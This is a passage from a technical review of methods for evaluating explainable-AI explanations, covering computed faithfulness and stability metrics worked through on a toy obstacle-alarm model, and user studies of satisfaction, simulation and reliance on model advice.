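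The seminar also concluded that the relevant criteria depend on the purpose. When explanations are used to improve a model, the main outcome is performance, and researchers should compare improvements made with and without explanations. For auditing, the report lists actual understanding, fidelity, stability, coverage and self-reported trust, and calls performance and reliance irrelevant. This makes it hard to use appropriate trust as a common outcome, because an auditor who investigates whether a hiring system discriminates needs to understand how it decides, not to get better at choosing when to follow its recommendations.

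### The same criterion under different names

In a talk at the seminar, Timo Speith reported preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. He noted that many of the terms overlap or are synonyms. The table matches criteria by their definitions. A dash means a list has no separate criterion for that requirement.

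| Requirement | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Löfström and colleagues | Stumpf and colleagues | Awadid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects what the model computes | Correctness | Fidelity | Fidelity | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Agrees with the model's outputs | Completeness | Fidelity | – | – | Fidelity |
| Same input, same explanation | Consistency | Consistency | Identity, stability | – | – |
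| Similar inputs, similar explanations | Continuity | Continuity | – | Stability | Sensitivity |
| Different cases, different explanations | Contrastivity | Plausibility | Separability, consistency | – | – |
| Short and simple | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony | – | – | – |
| Matches what people expect | Coherence | Plausibility | – | – | – |
| Meets the user's needs | Context | – | Explanation satisfaction | – | Usefulness |
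| Helps people know when to follow the model | – | – | Appropriate trust | Appropriate reliance | – |

The matches are approximate, but they show that surveys can use the same word for different requirements. "Stability" means that identical inputs get identical explanations in the meta-survey, and that similar inputs get similar explanations in the Dagstuhl report. An explainer that uses no randomness always meets the first requirement but may fail the second. "Consistency" can likewise mean either that the same input gets the same explanation or that different inputs get different ones.

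Shorter lists often include fidelity, consistency, stability and comprehensibility. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, all four appear in an influential framework that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec published in 2018. In that framework, "consistency" refers to explanations of different models. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) formally defines such properties and applies the definitions to LIME and SHAP. Formal definitions clarify what a score measures, but not which of the competing requirements a user needs.

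### What the 2024 list does to the claim of 2023

In a 2023 paper, the Confiance.ai programme reasoned that explainability is qualitative because it covers several needs. In the programme's 2024 review, Awadid and colleagues name six dimensions and describe a calculation for four of them. They measure fidelity by the average squared difference between the explanation's outputs and the model's near an input. At the input itself, the widest linear surrogate of the alarm outputs 1.725 and the model outputs 1.5, so the squared error there is about 0.05. They measure faithfulness by removing the words that the explanation marks as significant and recording how much the predicted probability falls.

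Testing monotonicity, which applies only to some methods, means adding features one at a time to an empty input and checking whether the probability of the correct class rises. They estimate sensitivity, their counterpart to continuity, by random sampling. They define interpretability as how easily experts can understand a system's internal workings, but give no measure for it. Usefulness is the only dimension they call qualitative.

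Awadid and colleagues do not repeat or discuss the 2023 claim, but their list undermines the inference, because most of its dimensions can be quantified. Even the label for usefulness applies mainly to the questionnaire they suggest. Researchers could instead measure performance with and without the explanation, as in application-grounded evaluation. Forward simulation could also quantify at least part of interpretability.

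The 2023 paper also observed that explainability has no unified scale, and this is still true. A squared error, a fall in probability and a questionnaire answer have no common unit. The 2024 review does not specify what value of any of them would be good enough for a safety-critical system.

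## Computed tests that need no people

Four of the six dimensions in the Confiance.ai review of 2024 rely on computed scores. Researchers have worked on some tests much more than others. Dembinsky and colleagues list 75 references for tests that use an explanation to decide how to change the input, but only 10 for tests that retrain the model and 5 for tests that randomize its weights.

### Neighbourhood fidelity

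Surrogates are the easiest explanations to test because they make predictions of their own. For a model f, a surrogate g and a neighbourhood Nₓ around the input x, the average squared error that Awadid and colleagues use is

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from Nₓ

Despite the name "neighbourhood fidelity", a lower value is better. If the neighbourhood contains only x itself, the score is called point fidelity.

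Three LIME surrogates approximate the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, at (1, 0.9, 1). They differ in how much weight they give to distant on-off combinations of the sensors. The table gives their errors.

| Weight factor per missing sensor | Squared error at the input | Average squared error over all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.203 |

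The two columns rank the surrogates in opposite orders because each surrogate was built as the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood. The choice of test neighbourhood therefore largely determines which surrogate scores best. The score also compares only outputs, so a surrogate can score well even if it relies on the wrong camera.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution makes no predictions, so most tests of attributions change the input and watch the model. In a deletion test, the program removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly and the area is large. With sₖ as the output after k of n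 steps, the area is

Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2, summed from k = 1 to n.

For the alarm, the gradient and the Shapley values both rank the first camera highest, then the radar, then the second camera (order A). Occlusion ranks the radar above the first camera (order B).

| | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After one sensor | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
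| After two sensors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After three sensors | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Area | 3.05 | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

For example, the deletion area for A is 1.45 + 1.15 + 0.45 = 3.05. B scores better on the deletion test and A scores better on the insertion test, and the entire difference comes from the first step. Removing the first camera barely lowers the output because the second camera takes over, but restoring the first camera alone brings the output to 1.

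Comparing the scores with random explanations does not show whether A or B is better. The six possible orders of three sensors have an average area of 2.85 on both tests. A is therefore better than chance at insertion and worse than chance at deletion, while B is the reverse.

Neither test contains an error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, separate tests of dependence, in which disturbing the important features should change the output, from tests of retained support, in which the important features alone should keep the output high. DeYoung and colleagues had proposed a pair of such scores for explanations that select a set of words R from a text:

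comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the probability of the predicted class. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, which is easy to misread. If each explanation of the alarm selects only its top sensor, A has a comprehensiveness of 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.5, and B has 0.5 and 1.0, so the two measures again rank A and B in opposite orders. If each selects its top two, both select the first camera and the radar, so they get the same scores.

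Another metric, the area between perturbation curves, is the area obtained by removing the least important features first, minus the ordinary deletion area. A gets 3.25 − 3.05 = 0.20 and B gets 2.75 − 2.65 = 0.10. A scores higher, but only because the subtraction gives the two areas equal weight.

### Tests that use the size of an attribution

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking. The gradient gives the second camera 0 and the Shapley value gives it 0.45, yet both explanations get the same areas. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also checks the numbers. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, it is

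E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

where φ is the attribution and I is a random change that the program subtracts from the input. The term φᵀI is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the fall that actually happens. Lower is better. Faithfulness correlation, by Bhatt and colleagues, removes random sets of features of a fixed size. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the fall in output and the sum of the attributions in each removed set, so 1 is the best score.

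The table gives both scores for the alarm, with each sensor either on or off.

| Test | Integrated gradients (1, 0, 0.5) | Shapley values (0.55, 0.45, 0.5) | Occlusion (0.1, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one sensor removed | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Infidelity, any combination removed | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Correlation, one sensor removed | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Correlation, two sensors removed | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.93 |

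Occlusion has a perfect correlation when the test removes one sensor at a time, because occlusion computes its scores the same way. When the test removes pairs, the correlation drops to −0.93. Removing both cameras lowers the output by 1, more than removing any other pair, but their occlusion scores add up to only 0.1, the lowest sum of any pair. Both rows use the same model, input and explanation, and differ only in one setting of the metric, the number of sensors removed at a time.

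### Two formulas for faithfulness

Awadid and colleagues give two formulas for faithfulness. The one they take from Du and colleagues is

1/N · Σ (y(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ without a))

where y is the predicted probability of a class and a stands for the words that the explanation marks as significant. Apart from the averaging over N texts, this is comprehensiveness. The score tends to grow with the number of marked words, so an explanation that marks the entire text can do very well. It is only fair to compare explanations of the same length.

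For the other, they cite Arya and colleagues and describe faithfulness as "the inverse of the Pearson Product-Moment correlation", with a range from −1 to 1. The printed formula is

−σₓᵧ / (σₓ + σᵧ)

The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two lists of numbers by the product of their standard deviations, but the printed formula divides it by their sum. For the alarm's occlusion scores and single removals, the covariance is 0.047 and both standard deviations are 0.216, so the Pearson correlation is 1, while the printed formula gives −0.11. If the same data were entered as percentages, the Pearson correlation would still be 1, but the printed formula would give −10.8, which is outside the stated range.

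The review calls σ²ₓᵧ the covariance, so σₓᵧ could also be read as its square root. The units then cancel, but a perfect correlation yields −0.5 at best, and a negative covariance has no real square root. Neither reading gives the correlation that the text describes. The simplest explanation is a misprint, with a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign.

The minus sign may be intended. The review does not define x and y, but y may be the probability that remains after each removal. If so, removing an important feature leaves a low probability, and a good explanation has a correlation near −1, which the minus sign turns into 1. That would match a related score by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the faithfulness estimate. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes this score as also running from −1 to 1, with 1 as the best value.

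Even with the sign corrected, the two formulas measure different things. The average fall is in units of probability and depends on how much the model's output changes, while the correlation has no unit and depends only on whether larger attributions go with larger falls. A model whose output hardly changes when words are removed could have an average fall near 0 and a correlation of 1. Awadid and colleagues add that in some methods the metric is interchangeable with fidelity. Their own formula for fidelity is a squared error, with 0 as the best value.

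*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) uses "fidelity" for a stricter requirement. An explanation must be sound, meaning true to the model, and complete, meaning that it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. The alarm's occlusion scores leave 0.9 of the output unexplained, so they fail this definition even though their correlation for single removals is 1. A faithfulness score of 0.9 in a safety report is therefore uninformative unless the report also gives the formula, the baseline and the number of features removed together.

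### Inputs unlike the training data

Zero is an ordinary reading for the alarm, but deleting pixels from a photograph can produce a picture unlike the training data. The output may fall only for that reason, a weakness that deletion tests share with perturbation heatmaps. Some explanations also lead to stranger pictures than others. One heatmap may scatter its highest values over single pixels while another concentrates them in one patch, so the same test damages the photograph in different ways.

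One remedy, usual in the insertion test, is to start from a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a blank one. Agarwal and colleagues instead add random noise to the important features, without removing any, and measure how much the prediction changes. Noise keeps the input more realistic, but it mainly tests small changes, which a saturated model may not react to.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) choose the baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature, by experiment. They study models that read scanned documents, where words, their positions and the page image each need a baseline. For every combination of candidate baselines, they replace 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features at random and record how much the model's performance falls. They then pick the baseline with the smallest fall for each type of input. They reason that all the candidates remove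 information, so any additional fall probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. For one model, they chose an average-coloured patch for images and, for text, the mask token that stands for a hidden word. However, a baseline might also cause a small fall because it leaves some information in place.

### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to compare explainers over a whole dataset. The program calculates an attribution for every image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with an uninformative value, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to the model being tested. If the new model's accuracy falls far more than it does after random removal, the explainer found pixels that mattered. The score is this fall in accuracy, usually measured at several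 shares of removed pixels.

Blank areas are no longer unusual inputs for the new model, but the explanations describe the original model. Suppose that engineers remove the alarm's first camera from all training data. The retrained alarm can learn to rely on the second camera, which nearly always agrees with the first, so its accuracy hardly changes. The test would then count the first camera as unimportant, although it determined the original alarm's output. Accuracy after retraining therefore shows whether the removed features held information that the remaining ones lack, which depends more on the data than on the original model.

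The shape of the blank areas can also reveal the class. If an explainer always marks a round region in pictures of balls and a long one in pictures of snakes, the new model can learn to classify the pictures by those shapes. Its accuracy then stays high, so a good explainer gets a poor score.

ROAR was designed to rank explainers, and it is reasonable to conclude that a method has a problem if it cannot beat random removal on any dataset. But an engineer cannot use ROAR to check whether one explanation of one installed model is right. It also requires retraining the model many times. Testing five explainers at five removal levels with three training runs each takes 75 runs, which is practical for a laboratory with a small image classifier but not with a large language model.

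### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Stability tests compare explanations with each other. A common score is max-sensitivity, which *XAI-Units* (2025) describes as a measure of robustness. For an explainer Φ and a radius r, it is

max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖, over all changes δ no larger than r.

A program cannot try every change to the input, so it tries a sample and keeps the largest difference it finds between explanations. If each of the alarm's sensors can change by at most 0.04, the first camera always stays ahead of the second, and the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients is about 0.04. If the limit is 0.06, the second camera can overtake the first. All the credit given to the cameras then moves from the first to the second, and max-sensitivity rises to 1.39. For Shapley values, it reaches only 0.10.

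Random sampling can easily miss this jump. If both cameras' readings change at random by up to 0.06, the second overtakes the first in about one sample out of 72. A program that takes ten samples will miss the jump 87% of the time and report that integrated gradients is stable.

A low max-sensitivity score is not evidence that an explanation is right, since an explainer that returns the same heatmap for every photograph scores exactly 0. High scores are ambiguous too, because the jump in integrated gradients reflects a real change of leading camera. The score is more useful alongside a measure of how much the model's output changed. Here the alarm's output moves by less than 0.1, so a user who only cares about the output would have reason to complain about the jump.

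### Randomizing the model's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The program calculates a heatmap, replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculates the heatmap at each stage. It scores how similar each new heatmap is to the original, for instance by the rank correlation of their pixels. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Using this test, researchers found that some popular heatmaps work much like edge detectors. A companion test trains the network on shuffled labels instead.

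Failing the randomization test is a serious result, but passing it means little because an explainer that returns fresh random noise each time also passes easily. The size of the change in the heatmap is also a poor way to rank explainers, since some resemblance between the heatmaps before and after randomization is legitimate. As long as the lower layers keep their trained weights, they pass on the same strong signals, and a faithful heatmap of the partly randomized network should still reflect them. Methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, also keep some of the picture's outline whatever the weights are.

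The choice of similarity measure can also affect the result. Suppose the randomization changes the radar's weight in the alarm from 0.5 to 2. The gradient changes from (1, 0, 0.5) to (1, 0, 2), and the occlusion scores change from (0.1, 0, 0.5) to (0.1, 0, 2). In both methods, the radar's score changes in proportion to its weight. But the gradient's ranking changes and the occlusion ranking does not, so a test that compares rankings would wrongly indicate that occlusion is insensitive to the weight.

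### Benchmarks with known answers

If researchers build the model or the data themselves, they can work out beforehand which features matter. *XAI-Units* tests explainers with a version of unit tests, the small checks with known results that programmers run on parts of their software. Dembinsky and colleagues found 12 references for tests that use a transparent model this way and 119 for datasets with known answers.

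Benchmarks built on synthetic models with known workings have exposed errors that fidelity scores missed. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments in which Guidotti compared explanations with those workings. As the number of features grew, explainers that return rules failed to recover all the features in the true conditions. Explainers that return attributions missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. Guidotti concluded that high fidelity can be misleading.

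A known model can still have more than one correct explanation. The alarm's formula is known, but it does not settle whether the cameras should get (1, 0), (0.55, 0.45) or (0.1, 0), because each pair correctly answers a different question. A benchmark that takes Shapley values as the truth will mark occlusion as wrong, and vice versa. The correct explanation is much clearer for features that the model ignores. If the alarm also received the air temperature but never used it, any explainer that gave the temperature a large share of the output would be wrong for all of these questions. Benchmarks are therefore most convincing when they test for irrelevant features or for separate terms like the radar's, and least convincing when features can substitute for each other.

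They also do not show whether an explainer that works on a small synthetic model will work on a large network. Stefanowski adds that there are too few well-prepared datasets with precise annotations of the expected explanation. Human annotations for a real network do not solve this problem, since they tend to test plausibility.

### How far the metrics agree

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues checked metrics for heatmaps with reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure what they should. Metrics that measure the same property should rank explainers similarly. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the metrics correlated only weakly, and the best explainer by one metric was often the worst by another. Some metrics also depended strongly on settings whose influence their inventors had not documented. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reached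 a similar verdict, describing fidelity metrics as "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" (quoted by Shanklin and colleagues).

Weak correlation could mean that the metrics are noisy measurements of one property or accurate measurements of several. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they measure several. They construct a model with four on-off features and three attributions for the same output. One attribution has the best infidelity, another the best sufficiency and the third the best comprehensiveness. All three scores are exact, so measurement error cannot explain the disagreement. Odd model behavior cannot explain it either, since switching a feature on never lowers the output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics disagree because the explanations come with no statement of how to interpret them. An attribution can be read as a prediction of how the output will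 change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features, and each interpretation calls for a different test. In the alarm example, a maintenance engineer who wants to know which sensor the system cannot lose has a reason to use deletion. An investigator who wants to know which reading was enough to set off the alarm has a reason to use insertion.

The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but its attributions were chosen to produce them. To see how often metrics disagree in practice, Saifullah and colleagues applied 17 metrics to 13 explainers, using four models and eight collections of documents. Five faithfulness metrics ranked the explainers similarly. These included a deletion score, sufficiency, the area between perturbation curves and faithfulness correlation. Removing 40% or 60% of the features instead of 20% made little difference to faithfulness correlation, whereas changing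 the share removed in the alarm example reversed the result for occlusion. The hundreds of words on a page are probably less redundant than two cameras pointed at the same road.

Saifullah and colleagues consider two other metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, unsuitable for their setting. Infidelity, in a version that adds noise to the input, gave nearly the same value to all explainers except the two that use attention weights, and it did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. Monotonicity, one of the six dimensions in the Confiance.ai review, is 1 in this study if the output changes steadily in one direction as the features change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Slight noise broke the pattern, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Among four metrics for the simplicity of an explanation, three correlated moderately with each other (0.54 to 0.66) and almost not at all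 with the fourth.

Saifullah and colleagues recommend occlusion as the most reliable explainer overall, partly because it did best on faithfulness. But most of their faithfulness metrics may favor occlusion, because they work the same way it does, by replacing features with a baseline and recording the change in output. The study also used the same baselines for both. In the alarm example, this similarity gave occlusion a perfect score of 1 when the test removed one sensor at a time. The shared baselines may also explain why the five metrics agree. If those baselines produce unnatural inputs, all five metrics will be wrong in the same direction and can still agree with each other.

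## Assessment with people

Metrics cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone, even when they agree with each other, so researchers also need evidence from people. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 user studies. One scheme it summarises has four classes of measures: the goodness of the explanation, people's satisfaction with it, their mental model of the system, and their performance. Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires, while they can test mental models and performance with tasks that participants may fail.

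### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

In a rating study, participants use a system that explains its outputs and then rate how strongly they agree with statements about it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents scales for satisfaction with explanations and for trust. The satisfaction statements cover, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail and whether it helps the user understand how the system works. A participant's score is usually the average of their ratings. Trust scores can be compared with those of a control group that saw no explanation. Satisfaction scores have to be compared between different explanations, because people who saw no explanation have nothing to rate.

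To choose their statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked experts whether each one was essential and calculated a content validity ratio:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here nₑ of the N experts consider the statement essential. The ratio is 0.5 if 9 of 12 do, and 0 if half do. A high ratio means that experts think the statement belongs in the questionnaire, but not that better explanations get higher ratings.

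Researchers also check whether the statements in a scale measure the same thing, often with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ²)

where k is the number of statements, σᵢ² the variance of the ratings for statement i, and σ² the variance of participants' total scores. If the ratings are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the separate variances add up to, and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed six statements about how well users feel they can predict a system, starting from 60 candidates. The scale's alpha was 0.874 in a study with 200 people. Many studies of explanations instead use a question that the researchers wrote for the occasion. If there is only one such question, they cannot calculate alpha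 at all.

### Explanations without content

If satisfaction reflects quality, people should give low ratings to explanations that contain no information. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", after a 1970s experiment in which Langer and colleagues found that people often accept an empty reason for a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations on 189 people recruited online and divided into three groups of 63. Participants chose the ages at which people in invented scenarios should claim their US Social Security pension to receive the most money. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each. One group saw nothing else. A second group also read placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third read "actionable" explanations, for example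 that this person will live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the test, the average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but the difference between actionable explanations and none fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The actionable group earned larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus for a choice fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error, so all errors of four years or more earned no bonus.

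Participants were nonetheless about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, here half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). But only one of the three statements behind this score mentions explanations; the other two are about enjoying the agent and the collaboration. Participants also rated separate statements about whether the explanations had helped, and for these the study showed neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence. The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the experiment tests the questionnaire rather than a system that generates explanations.

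Shymanski and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are mixed. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations, which contain no real information, increased trust in a system recommending healthy food as much as real ones did. But Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. This may be because people can see at once that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, while a sentence that explains nothing can still be true. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it, so ratings can also depend on whether the questionnaire comes before or after the test.

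### Simulation tests

Forward simulation is one way to test whether people understand a model. Suppose participants have studied an explanation of the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, at (1, 0.9, 1) and must predict its output at (0.5, 0.8, 1). The correct answer is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A participant who uses the gradient (1, 0, 0.5) as a set of weights will predict 1.0, an error of 0.3. A participant who scales each Shapley value (0.55, 0.45, 0.5) in proportion to its sensor's reading will predict 0.275 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.175, an error of 0.125. Researchers average such errors over many inputs and compare them with those of a control group that saw the same examples without explanations.

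Participants can easily score well on such a test without understanding the model. If they see Shapley values for the test input itself, they can add them up to get the output. They can also give the correct answer to the underlying question, since an accurate model usually gives that answer too.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They hid the explanations of the test inputs and balanced those inputs between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. Participants first studied some of the model's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The score was each participant's rise in accuracy between the two rounds. In the counterfactual version, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output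 for an altered copy of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods, including LIME, anchors and a prototype model, on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data, and the prototype model helped in the counterfactual test. The study collected just over 2,000 responses, about 100 for each combination of method, data type and test. With 100 responses, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 5 percentage points, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

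The participants also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how well the participants answered.

Schuff and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger experiment. Their 200 participants saw 20 sentences from invented restaurant reviews, each labeled positive or negative by a program. Half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw the importance of each word as a heatmap or a bar chart, and some could try out sentences of their own. All then predicted how the program would label new sentences. Heatmaps made people feel better able to predict the program than bar charts did, although both showed the same information. The format had no detectable effect on how often they were right (p = 0.24). Random noise in the program made people's predictions worse, but they did not feel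 less able to predict.

The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues report that the two are associated in a statistical model that also includes trust, time and other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. Because the association between feeling and correctness appears only after adjusting for the other factors, it is weak support for using the questionnaire instead of a test. Schuff and colleagues recommend using both.

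Even people who can predict a model may not be good at supervising it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models used either two or eight features but made nearly the same predictions, and only some participants could see how the model calculated the price. Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of a two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely than other participants did. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

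### Accepting and overruling advice

In a joint task, participants see a case and the model's recommendation and then make the decision themselves. Researchers can compare their performance with that of people working alone, of the model alone, or of people who see the recommendation without an explanation. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. For decisions with two options, the share of correct decisions is

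A = p · f + (1 − p) · o

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, f is the share of right recommendations that people follow, and o is the share of wrong ones that they overrule. Appropriate reliance means that both f and o are high.

An explanation can improve accuracy A without improving people's judgement. Suppose it makes people more likely to accept any recommendation, so that f rises by 10 percentage points and o falls by 10. If the model is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points. If the model is right only half the time, accuracy does not change. Studies need to report f and o separately, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish greater acceptance from better judgement.

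*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with models about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and to answer questions from a law school admission test. People and model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation both when it was right, which raised f in the formula, and when it was wrong, which lowered o.

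Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, compared a joint task with easier substitutes. In the joint task, participants judged the fat content of meals with a model's help. The substitute task was a form of forward simulation. Results on the substitute task did not predict results on the joint task. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance either, even when the ratings and the performance came from the same people on the same task. Schuff and colleagues summarise the study as showing that users could prefer and trust one version of the system but perform worse with it.

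### Where explanations improved decisions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) studied experts doing realistic work. Factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 assessments in total, which corresponds to 48 workers. In the United States, 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the model's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score.

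The table gives averages in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faulty cases and accuracy on faultless cases, so nobody can score well just by approving everything.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Right recommendations followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
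| Wrong recommendations overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps helped the factory workers both to accept correct recommendations and to overrule wrong ones. The radiologists also became more accurate overall, but they overruled fewer wrong recommendations, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. If radiologists accepted correct recommendations and overruled wrong ones at the same rates with other models, heatmaps would raise their accuracy from 69.5% to 75.8% with a model that is right 80% of the time. With a model that is right 30% of the time, perhaps because a hospital has installed a new type of scanner, heatmaps would lower their accuracy from 62.1% to 60.2%. Heatmaps would not change their accuracy with a model that is right about 42% of the time.

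The difference between the two groups may come from how easily they could check a heatmap. A worker who sees a highlighted spot on a circuit board can compare it with the reference image that Siemens provides as standard, which shows a faultless product. A radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow in a highlighted region is a lesion. The experiments differed in too many other ways to test this explanation. The heatmaps did not significantly affect decision speed in either experiment.

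Explanations have also helped people judge texts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies and defines the value of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. When participants had to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper also estimates how much people could gain by making the best use of explanations. Most of the potential gain would come from helping them use information in the text itself, which could raise their accuracy by roughly 10% to 15% over what they achieve with the model's prediction alone.

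Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that explanations help on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new studies appear, finds that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone. It does not find average "synergy", in which people and AI together outperform the better of the two. People improved more in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002) and in studies where the AI alone was stronger than people alone (p = 0.007). The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that the explanations caused the greater improvement.

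*Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, which found that people performed better with explainable AI and that explanations were more effective for text than for tables. Senoner and colleagues warn that some studies compare explainable AI only with people working alone. In such studies, an improvement may come entirely from the AI's recommendation rather than its explanation. Schuff and colleagues report that another meta-analysis, by Haag, found no significant difference between types of explanation.

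Together, the studies suggest that explanations help most when people can check them against something they can see, and when the model is usually right. Being able to check an explanation would improve people's judgement, but when the model is usually right, explanations can raise accuracy even if they only make people more willing to agree with it.

### Whether computed metrics predict human results

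Computed metrics would be much more useful if they predicted how well an explanation works for people. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eight variants of Shapley values. The variants differ in what replaces an absent feature, such as zero, the feature's average, or values from similar cases. In the alarm example, this choice changed the credit given to the cameras when one lens was dirty.

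The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets covering areas such as credit, maternal health and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short sentences based on them. In the control condition, they saw no explanation. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each participant worked under several conditions, and the statistical analysis of the 3,735 reviews accounted for differences in experience and case difficulty.

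The table shows four of the variants. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If an analyst is right in 80% of cases, her odds are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise them to 6 to 1, or 86% of cases. The ratios for confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for an absent feature | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
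|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
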